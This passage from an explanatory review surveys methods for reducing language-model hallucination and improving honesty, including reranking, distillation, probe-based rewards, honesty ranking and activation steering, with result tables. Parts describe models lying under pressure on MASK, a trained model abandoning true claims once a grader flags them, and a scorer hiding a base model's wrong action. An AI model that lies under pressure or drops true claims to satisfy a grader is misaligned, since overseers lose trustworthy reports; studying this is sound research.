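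This is close to a test of contextual hallucination, but the results include no separate check of faithfulness. The entailment ratings could have improved because the summaries left out numbers, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment.

Distillation can also be repeated. Taking the best of two answers from a model that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and ten rounds would match best-of-1,024. This could make rare answers common. If the base model gives the right answer 0.5% of the time, choosing among sixteen candidates with a perfect scorer raises this to 8%. If training reproduced that exactly, a second round would raise it to 72%, and a reranker would need 256 candidates to match that.

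Repeated rounds would compound a flawed scorer's mistakes in the same way. In the bridge example, one round of best-of-16 would produce the invented ceremony 28% of the time, and a second round would raise this to 99%. The gain in the first example also depends on training with that question or a very similar one, since learning when one bridge opened doesn't teach the model when another did.

Some researchers keep reranking and train the model to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this lets the model keep giving varied answers, because only one of the $n$ samples has to be good. Reinforcement learning appeared to reduce this variety in both WebGPT and GopherCite. Experiments in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) support the approach for mathematics. Fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter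 Gemma model on the best of 16 solutions raised its best-of-$n$ accuracy, but training it specifically for best-of-$n$ raised that accuracy more.

### Probes as training rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that uses probes both to train a model and to choose among its outputs. The system is built on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with twelve billion parameters. All seven researchers worked at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

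The system corrects long answers as the model writes them:

1. One probe locates checkable claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that each is hallucinated. The system flags claims at or above 0.7.
2. A prompt asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct the flagged claim and to write a short continuation that does so.
3. Two further probes, one for corrections and one for withdrawals, rate the result. During training, the rating is the main part of the reward. In use, the system generates 32 versions, takes a majority vote on which action to choose and keeps the highest-rated version with that action.
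4. The system inserts the result after the flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there.

To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly five million claims from the answers and checked them with web search, marking 23% as unsupported. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempts to correct these unsupported claims fixed the error without adding a new one.

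The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward merely by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rating the outputs with Gemini for 300 training steps would have cost at least \$344,000, compared with about \$3,800 for the probes.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new prompts. The following table shows how this reduction arises at each stage of the system, using averages from three runs.

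| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the net effect of corrections | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only ten points come from the trained model writing fewer hallucinations on its own. The largest share comes from inserting corrections into the text, after which the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Answers with insertions contain about 7% fewer claims, too small a drop to explain the effect. The last 13 points count hallucinations that the model fixed or withdrew, minus true claims that it spoiled. These hallucinations remain in the answer, followed by text such as "actually, let me check that", so readers still see them.

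Part of the benefit requires no further training of the language model. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model had 31% fewer hallucinations. After supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data, the reduction was 39% in a single run. The reinforcement-trained model had about 57% fewer hallucinations with one version per correction, and choosing the best of 32 versions added only about one percentage point.

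The next table compares training and reranking on a narrower task. It covers only claims that the probe correctly flagged, with no corrections inserted into the answers.

| Model | Versions per claim | Fixed | Properly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4.2% | 12.9% |
| Original | 32 | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| Original | 256 | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Trained | 1 | 16.5% | 35.7% |
| Trained | 32 | 22.9% | 32.4% |

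One attempt by the trained model is better than the best of 256 attempts by the original. But when the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the trained model almost never kept it, while the original kept it 37% of the time with one attempt. The reward encouraged this, because the model got no reward for keeping a flagged claim. The system therefore depends heavily on the probe, which missed 44% of the hallucinations and was wrong in 15% of its flags.

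In about 3% of answers, a bad correction derailed the text. In one answer, the model corrected a detail of a court case, wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. Results on standard benchmarks changed little, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. The probes may therefore have learned to reproduce its mistakes, which would inflate the 58%. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but using a different grader would provide stronger evidence.

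*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen internal scorer in training. The system plans a query, selects evidence and writes an answer. Its reward combines agreement with a reference answer and a hallucination score based on the outputs of attention heads. Across three base models, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than for the strongest similar system trained without that score.

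The scorer was trained on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, which come without documents, so it may be poorly suited to contextual hallucination. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an answer about the Eiffel Tower adds the number of iron parts and rivets, which the supplied passage doesn't mention. These figures are widely published, so a scorer that detects falsehood might not flag them.

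### Ranking answers for honesty before training

WHAT uses reranking mainly to prepare training data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, start with 2,000 questions that have reference answers and many more that don't. They fine-tune the base model on the first group, then generate several complete answers to each question by beam search and grade them:

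| Answer | Honesty value |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3 |
| Admits uncertainty, and the model usually can't answer the question | 2 |
| Admits uncertainty, but the model can often answer the question | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 |

The model counts as able to answer a question if more than 10% of its sampled answers are correct. A small network called the honest head learns to rank complete answers using the base model's internal state at each answer's last token. Xie and colleagues then combine the honest head's score with the base model's own probability to pick an answer to each unlabelled question, and fine-tune the model on these answers. The fine-tuned model does not need the honest head.

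They also tested the honest head as an ordinary reranker, without the last round of fine-tuning. The table gives honesty scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Fine-tuning on labelled data | With reranking | After fine-tuning on reranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 67.3 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| SQuAD, without its documents | 57.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
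| Non-AmbigQA | 59.5 | 61.7 | 62.9 |

Reranking alone provides about two thirds to three quarters of the total gain. Fine-tuning keeps that gain without having to generate several answers, and adds one or two points more. The pattern was the same for Gemma, although the paper's two sets of Gemma results don't agree.

The honesty score averages how often the model admits uncertainty on questions it can't answer and how often it doesn't on questions it can answer. A model that always or never admits uncertainty would score 50. On PopQA, the final Llama model admitted uncertainty on 60% of the questions it couldn't answer and 15% of those it could.

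This measures whether a model abstains when it should, rather than whether its statements match what it represents as true. In the training data, a lucky guess ranks above an admission of uncertainty. If a model gives the right year for a bridge in one attempt out of twenty, the question counts as one it can't answer, but the right year still gets the highest value. Fine-tuning on such an answer could teach the model to guess.

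### Costs and lasting effects

| | Guided decoding and reranking | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | Extra scoring, and usually extra text, every time | One ordinary answer after a large initial cost |
| Access | Finished text for reranking; next-token probabilities or activations for some other methods | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Adjustability | A new scorer or setting for each request | Usually another training run |
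| Coverage | Only answers that the base model can produce | Can make rare answers common or add facts from outside text |
| Persistence | Ends when someone removes the scorer | Stays in the weights, including any side effects |

Whether training or reranking uses less computation often depends on the number of questions. If a training run uses as much computation as a million ordinary answers and gives the same quality as best-of-16, training uses less in total after about 67,000 questions, because reranking generates fifteen extra answers for each one. A hospital that asks a few hundred difficult questions a month would probably do better with reranking, while a search engine would reach 67,000 questions almost immediately.

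Guided decoding is easier to adjust than a trained model when requests have different needs. An operator can check one answer against a contract and the next against a medical guideline, or give completeness more weight for one user than for another. A trained model can also respond to a supplied document, but changing its balance between precision and completeness usually requires retraining, unless it was trained with a way to control that balance.

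Training can teach a model answers that the base model doesn't already give, but training on unfamiliar facts can also teach it to guess, as Kang and colleagues found. Distillation reduces this risk by training the model on its own answers, though the model can then learn only from answers that were sampled.

Neither guided decoding nor training has consistently performed better. Supervised fine-tuning beat KCTS, a guided decoding method, on groundedness, and two fine-tuned caption models produced captions with fewer invented objects than any guided model. But in one reproduction, five factuality-training methods brought almost no improvement.

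### Truer output and honest models

If a model still represents Sydney as Australia's capital, selecting "Canberra" as its output makes the output more accurate but doesn't make the model more honest, because the answer conflicts with what the model represents as true.

The usual reply is that people use the whole system, not the base model on its own. The MASK benchmark can be used to test this reply. It compares answers given under pressure with answers to neutral questions, and because it relies on what the model writes, it can treat the base model and scorer as a single system.

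In the promotional brochure example, the base model answers "Canberra" to neutral questions but writes "Sydney" under pressure. A scorer with access to an encyclopedia could reject "Sydney" in both situations. The system's statement would then match its neutral answer, and MASK would count it as honest, even though the base model would still lie without the scorer. If the base model instead represents Sydney as the capital, the same scorer could select "Canberra" both times. The system would then be accurate and honest by this test, although the base model was mistaken.

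This seems to be the relevant result for a reader who sees only text from the complete system. The distinction matters again when something bypasses the scorer. Suppose an assistant can also book flights, and a traveller asks to visit Australia's capital. A scorer that rates only the written reply may ensure that it says "Canberra", while the base model books a flight to Sydney. Anyone who copies the base model without the scorer will also get the original behaviour.

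Changing the weights doesn't guarantee honesty either. The trained model in *Features as Rewards* learned to withdraw or replace nearly every claim the system flagged, including true ones. The prompt includes a notice that a grader has flagged the claim, which resembles mild pressure to abandon it. If the model still internally represented a withdrawn claim as true, training had made it less honest in that situation while reducing hallucinations overall. Neither Prasad and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report MASK results, so we don't know how their training affects this kind of honesty.

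The claim that honesty requires new weights also faces a counterexample. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, raised MASK scores by editing activations while the model was running. They compared activations for honest and dishonest prompts, found the main direction of difference in each layer and added it to the model's internal state. The strength follows a bell curve over the layers:

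$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $\mu$ the layer with the strongest edit and $\sigma$ the width of the curve. With $\mu = 16$ and $\sigma = 4$, layer 12 gets 61% of the maximum strength and layer 8 gets 14%.

| Model | Honesty, no edit | One layer edited | Bell curve over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
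| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0 with the bell curve. On that model and Qwen-2.5-7B, the edits also raised honesty more than fine-tuning small adapters towards the same directions. Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and appear to include that quarter in the final averages, so the gains may be somewhat too high. The results leave out accuracy and don't show whether the models' statements became truer.

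Activation editing shows that a model can behave more honestly with its weights unchanged, though it isn't classifier-guided decoding. A direct test of guided decoding would run MASK on the same base model with and without a factual scorer, and on a version trained with that scorer's ratings. Testers would need to ask the neutral questions both with and without the scorer. If pressure still changed the base model's answers when it ran alone but no longer changed them when it ran with the scorer, the scorer would have made only the combined system more honest.
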